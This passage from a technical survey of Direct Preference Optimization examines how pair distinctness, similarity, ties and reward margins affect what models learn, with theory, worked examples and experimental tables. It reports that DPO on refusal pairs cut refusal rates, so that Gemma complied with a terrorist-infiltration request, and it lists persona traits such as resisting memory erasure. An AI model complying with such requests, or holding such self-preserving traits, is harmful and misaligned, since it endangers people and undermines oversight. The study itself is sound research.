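Here $W_B$ is the initial boundary, $v$ is larger when the statements on each side cluster more tightly, and $c_n'$ limits the size of the hidden states relative to $D$. The guaranteed rate of improvement is thus proportional to $D$, but the guarantee holds for fewer steps as $D$ grows.

Even after the largest permitted number of steps, the guaranteed total rise in similarity is less than 0.01, unless the boundary starts out pointing the wrong way. For a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, the conditions also limit $D$ to 4, although a hidden state whose entries are around 1 in size has a length of about 64.

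A third theorem is meant to turn this into a guarantee of accuracy for examples that lie far enough on the correct side of the ideal boundary. However, no example can meet its condition, because the required distance is greater than the length of the longest hidden state that the proof allows. An earlier line of the proof has a weaker condition that examples can meet once the model's boundary is within 45 degrees of the ideal one. So the theory gives good reason, mostly through the first-step calculation, to expect models to learn distinct traits faster, but it doesn't predict how much faster in a real training run.

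### Loss curves for single traits

Im and Li tested the prediction on Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements for and 500 against each trait. They ranked five traits from least to most distinct: belief in average utilitarianism, willingness to build an AI with different goals, a wish to keep options open, a desire not to have one's memory erased, and belief in Buddhism. When they trained only the output layer of Llama-2-7B, the loss fell faster and the weights changed faster for the more distinct traits. The change in the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as the first-step calculation suggests.

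They then trained all of the model's parameters for one pass through the data. The model still learned the more distinct traits faster, on both training and held-out statements, at values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1. The results were similar for Mistral 7B.

Full training used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. This largely removes the advantage of a longer gradient, the subject of Theorem 4.1. But a step of the same length still produces a larger margin when the two groups lie further apart, which may be why the ranking stayed the same with AdamW. The hidden states also change during full training, which the theory doesn't cover.

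Five traits is a small sample, and the traits differ in more than distance. Two groups whose averages are 2 units apart are easy to separate if each is tightly packed, but hard if each is 10 units wide. Im and Li control for spread in their theorems but not in their choice of traits. A more convincing test would measure $D$, spread and training speed for every trait in the dataset and check how well distance predicts speed when spread is held fixed.

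Full training also pushed the preferred and non-preferred statements further apart and made each group more compact. In Im and Li's experiments, this separation sped up retraining on reversed labels.

### Which trait learns first?

Preference datasets usually teach several behaviours at once. For $m$ behaviours with equal numbers of examples, let $b_i$ be the average hidden state of the preferred examples of behaviour $i$ minus that of the non-preferred ones. Since all examples start with equal weight, the first update is proportional to the average of these vectors:

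$$\bar b=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m b_i$$

The step raises the average implicit margin for behaviour $i$ by $\frac{\eta\beta^2}{4}\,\bar b\cdot b_i$. Im and Li rescale this dot product to define the priority level

$$P_i=\frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the vectors. The denominator is the same for every behaviour in the mixture, so the priority levels rank the behaviours by how much they gain from the first step.

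Suppose two behaviours have $b_1=(3,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, so the first is three times as distinct. The average is $\bar b=(1.5,\,0.5)$, and its dot products with $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 4.5 and 0.5. The first behaviour therefore gets 90% of the combined gain. The table also shows what happens if $b_2$ keeps its length but points in other directions.

| $b_2$ | $\bar b\cdot b_1$ | $\bar b\cdot b_2$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ |
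|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.95 | −0.11 |

If the vectors point in similar directions, training on the distinct behaviour also helps the indistinct one. If they point in partly opposite directions, the first step makes the indistinct behaviour worse, even though its own labels alone would improve it. This resembles a conflict between objectives, but the labels concern different prompts and conflict only because of how the model represents them.

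In the first row the vectors are at right angles, so training on the distinct behaviour does not interfere with learning the other. Trained separately, the two behaviours would have gains of 9 and 1, and mixing them halves both gains because each behaviour accounts for half the examples. The second behaviour is slow because its own examples lie close together. As the first behaviour's margins grow, its examples lose weight in the gradient, so a larger share of later updates goes to the second. The main risk is that a developer stops training when the average loss looks low but the less distinct behaviour is only partly learned. In this example, giving the second behaviour's examples nine times the weight would equalise the initial gains.

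Im and Li tested the formula by training Llama-2-7B on two pairs of traits. The first pair was risk seeking and a trait described as acting as if one wants to help humans without caring about it. These traits had a large gap in priority, and one trait's loss fell much faster than the other's. The second pair was a desire to influence the world and belief in Islam. These had a small gap, and their loss curves stayed close. The same happened with full training and, using different pairs of traits, with Mistral 7B.

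This ranking does not depend on how important a behaviour is. Im and Li warn that DPO may learn some political or ideological views before less distinct behaviours that matter more. The formula makes this risk easy to check before training, because a developer can compute every $b_i$ from the starting model.

### Learning many values at once

In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) study how much data DPO needs as the number of values grows. They again train only the output layer on single-token answers. Each of the $K$ values has one group of $Q$ examples for it and another of $Q$ examples against it. The hidden states in each group follow a normal distribution, and the centres of the two groups are the same distance apart for every value, so no value is more distinct than another. The directions separating each value's two groups are at right angles to one another, and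 all the hidden states share a common component.

The analysis follows the implicit margin $m_j$ of each example $j$ through training. With $N$ examples in total and $\tau$ as the inverse of the learning rate,

$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\,s_{ij}\;g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)$$

The factor $s_{ij}$ is 2 if examples $i$ and $j$ have the same chosen and rejected tokens, −2 if those tokens are swapped, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. So one example affects another only if they share a token and the model represents their prompts in related ways.

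If each value has its own answer tokens and the groups are compact, the equation gives a starting rate of about $\beta^2/(K\tau)$ for every margin. The proof bounds the growth of each training margin between an eighth of this rate and five times it, for long enough that all the margins become positive. With ten values, each is therefore learned at a tenth of the speed of a single value. This is mostly because each value supplies only a tenth of the examples, and ten times as many steps would make up for it.

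For new examples of the same values, the error rate satisfies, again with high probability,

$$\text{error}\;\le\;2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

An error means that the implicit margin is zero or negative, so a pair may count as correct even when the model gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the rejected one. The proof stops when margins are at most $\log 3$. At $\beta=0.1$, training therefore can't have reversed the model's preference by that point if the rejected answer was initially more than about 59,000 times as probable as the preferred one.

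For ten values, Im and Li put the requirement at more than 875 examples per value. $Q$ counts the examples on each side, so the total per value is about 1,750. The bound falls below 5% at $Q\approx880$ for 10 values, 995 for 100 and 1,108 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 examples per side, which is the logarithmic growth that Im and Li call a scaling law.

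An upper bound on error shows only that this growth in the number of examples is enough, though they write that it is necessary. Fewer examples might work as well. The "high probability" also depends on an unspecified constant, so the figure of 880 is not a reliable basis for planning a dataset.

Im and Li ran their experiments on newer models, first checking the assumed geometry in Llama-3.1-8B. Hidden states for different traits were similar overall, but once they subtracted the shared component, the traits' directions were nearly at right angles to each other. They then trained the model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 traits, and the margins grew more slowly with more traits. The next table shows results at the end of full training for two other models.

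| Number of traits | Mistral 7B v0.3, test error | Mistral 7B v0.3, average training margin | Qwen3 8B Base, test error | Qwen3 8B Base, average training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

Test error rises roughly linearly with the number of traits, with $R^2$ values of 0.95 for Mistral, 0.99 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. This matches the form of the bound, which is proportional to $K$ when $Q$ is fixed. But no trait appears in more than one of the four sets in the table. The single trait was rule utilitarianism, while the set of eight included conservative politics, support for gun rights and a desire to be more creative. Im and Li found in earlier work that some traits are much harder to learn than others, so part of the increase in error may come from the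 choice of traits.

These experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. With about 450 training statements per side, the bound on the error rate for a single trait is 18, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also requires at least 820 examples per side for a hidden state of 4,096 entries, and no two values can have the same pair of answers, a condition that fails if every trait used "Yes" and "No". So the results support the general claim that more values need more training, but not the logarithmic law. They also don't test the earlier ranking by distinguishability, which is still based on Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B.

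### From one word to a long response

The responses in most preference pairs are hundreds of tokens long. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that different tokens can produce very different gradients, yet DPO multiplies all of these gradients by the same $\beta$. A single distance between two averages can't describe each token's contribution.

The yes/no analysis works because the gap between two log-probabilities is a linear function of one hidden state. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), this holds exactly for a long response only at the position where the two responses first diverge. The tokens before that point cancel, as in the addition problem. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes this as a drawback because DPO doesn't directly push the model towards shared tokens that it should produce more confidently. After the responses diverge, each has its own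 hidden states, so the softmax sums no longer cancel.

Im and Li derive the equation for multi-token responses in their paper on diverse values. As in the single-token version, each token's implicit reward depends on dot products between hidden states. But the equation has extra terms that depend on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which change throughout training. Im and Li offer no guarantee on training accuracy or error for long responses.

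The finding about consistency is the part of the result most likely to carry over. If every rejected response in a dataset opens with flattery and every chosen one goes straight to the answer, the pairs differ in the same tokens at a similar position, much as they do with "Yes" and "No", and each pair reinforces the others. In a dataset of factual corrections, one pair may differ in a date and the next in the name of a river. The overlap factor $s_{ij}$ for those tokens would be close to zero, so learning one correction should help little with the next. On this reasoning, DPO should learn a consistent difference in style sooner than a varied set of facts, even if raters care far more about the facts.

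Two other theoretical results cover whole responses, but they use differences in preference or reward instead of distance in the representation. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a prompt's preference variance, which measures how much the preference probability varies between pairs of responses to it, limits the size of the prompt's DPO gradient. Like Theorem 4.1, this is an upper bound, so the model can't learn much from prompts with low variance, but it may not learn much from the others either. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives faster convergence for pairs with larger margins, but its proof assumes that training starts from a model that gives every response the same probability, which is far from true of a pretrained language model.

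## Pairs that are nearly identical or equally good

Im and Li use distinguishability to compare whole groups of examples. Within a single pair, DPO can make both responses less likely if they are alike in wording or in the model's internal representation. When neither response is better, DPO still trains the model to prefer one, though a careful rater would not.

### How a chosen response loses probability

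Likelihood displacement is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, with GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. From the first pass to the last, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 nats, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the loss was very low even though the chosen responses had become less likely.

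Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to the overlap between two gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters by $c\,(g_w-g_l)$, where $c$ combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

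$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows by $c\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less probable when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. That can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, as Yuan and colleagues often found in practice. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both responses may become more probable.

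Suppose $g_w=(10,0)$ and $c=0.001$. If the rejected gradient is $(0,\,10.5)$, the two gradients are orthogonal, and one step raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 nats and lowers the rejected one's by 0.11. If the rejected gradient is $(10.5,\,0.5)$, the two are nearly parallel, and the same step lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 0.0050 nats and the rejected one's by 0.0055. The gap between them grows by 0.0005 nats, a tenth of what the chosen response loses.

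As two responses become more similar, the growth of the gap between them shrinks with the square of the distance between their gradients, while their shared movement shrinks only in proportion to that distance. The derivation by Cai and colleagues also implies that pairs of similar responses produce small updates, because each update follows the difference between the two responses' features. Such pairs can still do harm, because their gap grows so slowly that they keep their weight for many steps, and the shared movement adds up.

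### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, some other response must become more likely. For example, a model might have three possible answers, "Yes", "No" and "Never", with scores of 1, −1 and −2 for how affirmative they are. An answer's logit is its score times a hidden state $h$, plus a constant. The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never".

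Training raises "No" relative to "Never" by increasing $h$, because the difference between their numbers, $-1-(-2)=1$, is positive. Increasing $h$ by 1 changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes".

| Increase in $h$ | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.71 | 0.598 |

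The loss falls steadily while the model changes its answer to "Yes". In this model, "No" differs from "Never" in being less negative, so training it to prefer "No" makes it less negative in general.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they coined the term likelihood displacement. In a full model, each token has an output vector instead of a single number. When the model trains on one pair of single-token responses, every other token's log-probability changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, plus an amount that is the same for all of them. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, most of that meaning cancels in the difference, and the remaining direction may be largely unrelated to the chosen token.

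The experiments tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each model had a round of supervised training on the chosen token, then DPO training on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen and rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
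| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the chosen response's probability in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore not a reliable sign of harm by itself.

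Yuan and colleagues prove that, for single-token pairs, training raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. Their proof assumes that the hidden states are frozen and only the output layer is trained, so it does not cover the changes in $h$ that cause the problem here.

Training on many pairs together can also make chosen responses less probable. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair, which made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses had become less probable. They attribute this to an update for one response also changing the probabilities of others with related meanings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another pattern, "squeezing", in which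 both responses in a pair become less probable while probability concentrates on outputs that the model is already confident about.

### Edit distance and the CHES score

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. In 2024, Pal and colleagues observed that the probability of chosen responses fell when the pairs in a dataset had small edit distances. Yuan and colleagues worked out what happens at each token when two responses differ in only one.

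Tokens before the point where the two responses differ keep the same probability, and the chosen token at that point becomes more probable. The tokens after it become less probable, provided the model is more confident of each one after the chosen token than after the rejected one. These later tokens occur in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up in one context and down in the other. The downward push is stronger because a less probable token has a larger gradient, and the contexts are so similar that each push affects both.

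Suppose that where the two responses differ, the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the rejected token 0.3. After that, it gives each shared token 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one, with the remaining probability on a single alternative token. For a step of a given size, the differing token in the chosen response gains 0.8 units and each shared token after it loses 0.06. The paper's formula for the differing token has a sign error, but the token gains either way. Fourteen shared tokens are therefore enough to make the whole chosen response less probable.

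Yuan and colleagues checked this by training GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen one became more probable. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen response lost probability, and it lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". So a wrong digit at the end of a sum should do little to lower the chosen response's probability, but a wrong figure early in a long derivation is riskier if the rest of the wording stays the same.

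Most preference datasets don't consist of near-copies, and there edit distance is a poor guide. Razin and colleagues derived another measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all tokens of the chosen response, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A developer can compute it for a whole dataset in one pass, without any training.

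To compare the measures, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by each one, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset. The higher the CHES scores in a subset, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the subset with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance and the similarity of the two responses' last hidden states showed no such pattern. The chosen responses became more probable in almost all of the subsets selected by those two measures.

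CHES partly measures length. If every hidden state were the same vector $h$, the score for a preferred response of $L_w$ tokens and a rejected response of $L_l$ tokens would be $L_w(L_l-L_w)\|h\|^2$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real hidden states aren't identical, but in Llama 3 8B more than 99% of the dot products between them were positive, and pairs with high scores tended to have longer rejected responses. The difference in length alone would have been a useful baseline.

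### Training a model to refuse

Displacement caused serious harm when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse more unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from the model being trained, and labelled refusals as better than answers. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a small reward model chose the preferred one. Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals.

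| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites one of the prompts, which asks how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma refused at first and complied after training. Nothing in the data favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, and the training had no other aim, such as helpfulness, that could conflict with safety.

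The two refusals in each pair were similar and about equally good, but the arbitrary labels don't seem to be the main cause, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Most of the low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one answer, so a developer who can classify the responses could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only such pairs.

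### Keeping the chosen response up

Filtering discards most of the data, so much of the later work changes the loss instead. The simplest change adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen response, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the added term easily outweighs the DPO term. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, its upward push on the chosen response is 20 times as strong as DPO's at the start of training, and the ratio grows as DPO's weight shrinks.

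Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the implicit margin when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still approach its minimum when the rejected probability goes to zero, even if the chosen response stays improbable. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture:

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

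The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, so eventually only raising the chosen response's probability can reduce the loss. As long as a pair's loss stays at or below its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. But the proof covers only a single-pair dataset. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee no longer holds for those pairs.

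*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. If both log-ratios fall by 100 nats, plain DPO's loss doesn't change. With $f=0.95$ and $\beta=0.1$, the quantity inside the loss falls by 0.5, so the loss rises. However, the partition functions no longer cancel, so DPO's link to an ideal RLHF model is lost.

The motivation came partly from UltraFeedback, where one pair has "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected answer. In 71% of the test pairs, the gradients of the two responses overlapped positively. Llama 3 8B gave held-out chosen responses a much higher probability after training with $f=0.95$ than after DPO, with a perplexity of 4.5 against 19.0. The gains in answer quality were less consistent. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama and 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. Of the 16 settings of $f$, seven beat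 DPO with Llama and three with Qwen, and values near 0.5 were clearly worse. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the KL penalty. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its reference probability. The KL divergence averages $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimisation problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the solution gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. A penalty function whose minimum is at $t=1$ or above removes this cause of displacement, though they don't prove that it prevents displacement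 altogether.

The SquaredPO loss uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which changes each implicit reward from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta(\log t)/t$. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained with it on Reddit summaries, and win rates were measured against the original model.

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training but hardly improved on the starting model. One reason may be that $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e$, so the loss gives no incentive to raise a chosen response's log-probability by more than 1 nat over its whole length. The experiments also used standard DPO settings, which may have put SquaredPO at a disadvantage.

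Displacement also affects models that take images as input. *ACPO* (2026) shows that under DPO the chosen response's implicit reward rises briefly and then declines. The paper's asymmetric loss keeps that reward fairly steady by acting mainly on the rejected response.

There is little reason to make the chosen response more likely when the model being trained already writes better answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, note that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses. They therefore propose two losses, APO-zero, which raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and APO-down, which lowers the likelihood of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more. APO-down did better on the UltraFeedback pairs, and APO-zero did better when a stronger model had written the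 chosen responses.

### When neither response is better

Two equally good responses may share hardly any words, like the essays on closing a town centre to cars, and a single label still makes DPO favour one of them. According to a theorem in Kim and colleagues' study of sampling quality, a gradient step raises a response's probability if its observed win rate is higher than the model's implicit rewards predict. The predicted rate is one half at the start of training, so a single label, which gives the winner an observed rate of 1, raises the winner's probability. If the pair instead has two opposite labels, the observed rate is also one half and neither response's probability changes.

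Developers usually drop pairs that are nearly identical or equally good. The Llama 3 team trained only on pairs in which raters had marked the chosen response as better or significantly better than the rejected one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead keep the close pairs and label them as ties, using statistical models from Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970).

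The older of these, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$. With $m$ as the implicit margin of the first response over the second,

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(m-\alpha)-\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3$, so two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the first response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%.

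For a pair with a winner and reward margin $m$, the loss $-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)$ is the DPO loss with a constant target margin $\alpha$ of 1.1. Tie labels add an outcome that a constant target alone doesn't have, for pairs in which neither response leads by enough. The loss for a tied pair is lowest at $m=0$, so minimising it moves the margin toward zero from either side.

Davidson's model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the odds of winning versus losing the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The two models performed about equally well in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

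In the main experiment, the researchers trained BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model, to translate from Chinese to English. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For plain DPO, the translation with the slightly higher score in a tied pair was the winner. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the implicit margins on held-out pairs, at $\beta=0.1$.

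| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The mean margin for tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but in the first row large positive and negative margins cancel out. A model trained only on clear pairs gave nearly every tied pair a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Dropping ties from the data therefore doesn't teach a model to be indifferent between equally good responses. Adding ties to plain DPO narrowed the spread, though a margin of 4.8 still means 99% confidence. Adding them also shrank the margins on clear pairs. The tie models brought the margins on tied pairs closest to zero.

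Better margins did not improve translation quality. Adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered quality at almost every distance from the reference model. The tie models did only as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, though they stayed closer to the reference model. Results were similar for French to English translation and for Reddit summaries. For a developer who cares only about output quality, discarding ties is simpler and works about as well. A tie model is more useful when the implicit rewards have to be accurate, for instance to sort new pairs into wins and ties. The Rao-Kupper version identified 72% of held-out ties, compared with 33% for DPO trained on clear pairs.

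### Reward gap against similarity

Preference pairs can work well when the two responses have similar wording but a large reward gap. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama 3 8B Instruct's own answers, and used the revision as chosen and the original as rejected. In a second dataset, the chosen response was an answer GPT-4 Turbo had written from scratch. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, DPO's best result was a gain of 0.6 points with the revisions and a loss of 5.0 with the independent answers. On a later version of the benchmark, the figures were a gain of 5.1 and a loss of 3.1. Both sets of chosen responses came from the same strong model, so the closer wording probably helped by leaving fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

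Displacement may still have limited what DPO learned from the revisions. APO-zero gained 7.7 points on the first version of the benchmark, far more than DPO, but led DPO by only 0.9 points on the second.

In the table, "similar" refers to the model's representation as well as the wording, since edit distance alone predicts little in ordinary datasets.

| | Similar responses | Different responses |
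|---|---|---|
| **Large reward gap** | DPO learns a specific difference, such as a corrected figure. The margin grows slowly, and both responses may lose probability, especially if they share a long ending. A loss that holds up the chosen response can help. | The margin grows quickly, and the chosen response is more likely to gain probability. DPO also learns irrelevant differences, such as length or style. |
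| **Little or no reward gap** | DPO has almost nothing useful to learn, and probability may move to a third response. This is dangerous if that response has the opposite meaning, as with two refusals. Dropping the pair is safest. | DPO learns an arbitrary preference from a single label and may give the pair a large margin in either direction. Opposite labels or a tie label keep the margin near zero. |

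## Training on pairs with small and large explicit margins

The most direct way to test whether pairs with small explicit margins help or harm DPO is to group pairs by margin, train a separate model on each group and compare the results. In most such experiments, the small-margin group produces the weakest model. The reason is harder to establish, because the groups also differ in the quality of the chosen responses, the share of correct labels and often the number of pairs.

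### Seven points on the reward distribution

The usual method pairs the best sampled response with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that drawing more samples per prompt eventually made the trained models worse, even though it should give better chosen responses. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

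To see which pairs work best, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one, and the one closest to each of $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Each choice of two of these seven positions gives a dataset with one pair per prompt, so there are 21 datasets of about the same size. They trained four models on each dataset: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the base versions after fine-tuning on chat data.

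The pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ gave the best results in most cases. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it produced a win rate of 48.18%, compared with 43.1% for pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses of the 200. Moving the rejected response up to $\mu+\sigma$ reduced the win rate to 34.63%, which was still above the model's 23.75% before training. None of the 84 trained models scored below its starting point on this benchmark.

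Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: nearest $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Nearest $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Nearest $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Nearest $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Nearest $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
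| Nearest $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

When the highest-scoring response is used as the chosen one, the win rate is about the same whether the rejected response is average or two standard deviations below average. The win rate drops when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, and also when it is the lowest-scoring response.

Using the lowest-scoring of 400 responses instead of the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ lowers performance by 7 to 11 points. This is odd because, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest lies about $3\sigma$ below the mean, only one standard deviation further down. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss they plotted. They also argue that the score gap grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss saturates. But plain DPO's loss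 doesn't include the reward model's scores. It depends only on the implicit margin, which starts at zero for every pair. A more likely explanation, though nobody has tested it here, is that the worst of several hundred responses is often obviously broken, for example because it repeats itself or stops halfway. The model could quickly learn to avoid such faults, which would explain the low loss, without learning much about what makes one fluent answer better than another.

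They also tried rejected responses nearest $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$, which scored 44.1% and 43.6%. These results add little, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores averages about $2.7\sigma$ below the mean, so the response nearest either point is usually the lowest-scoring one.

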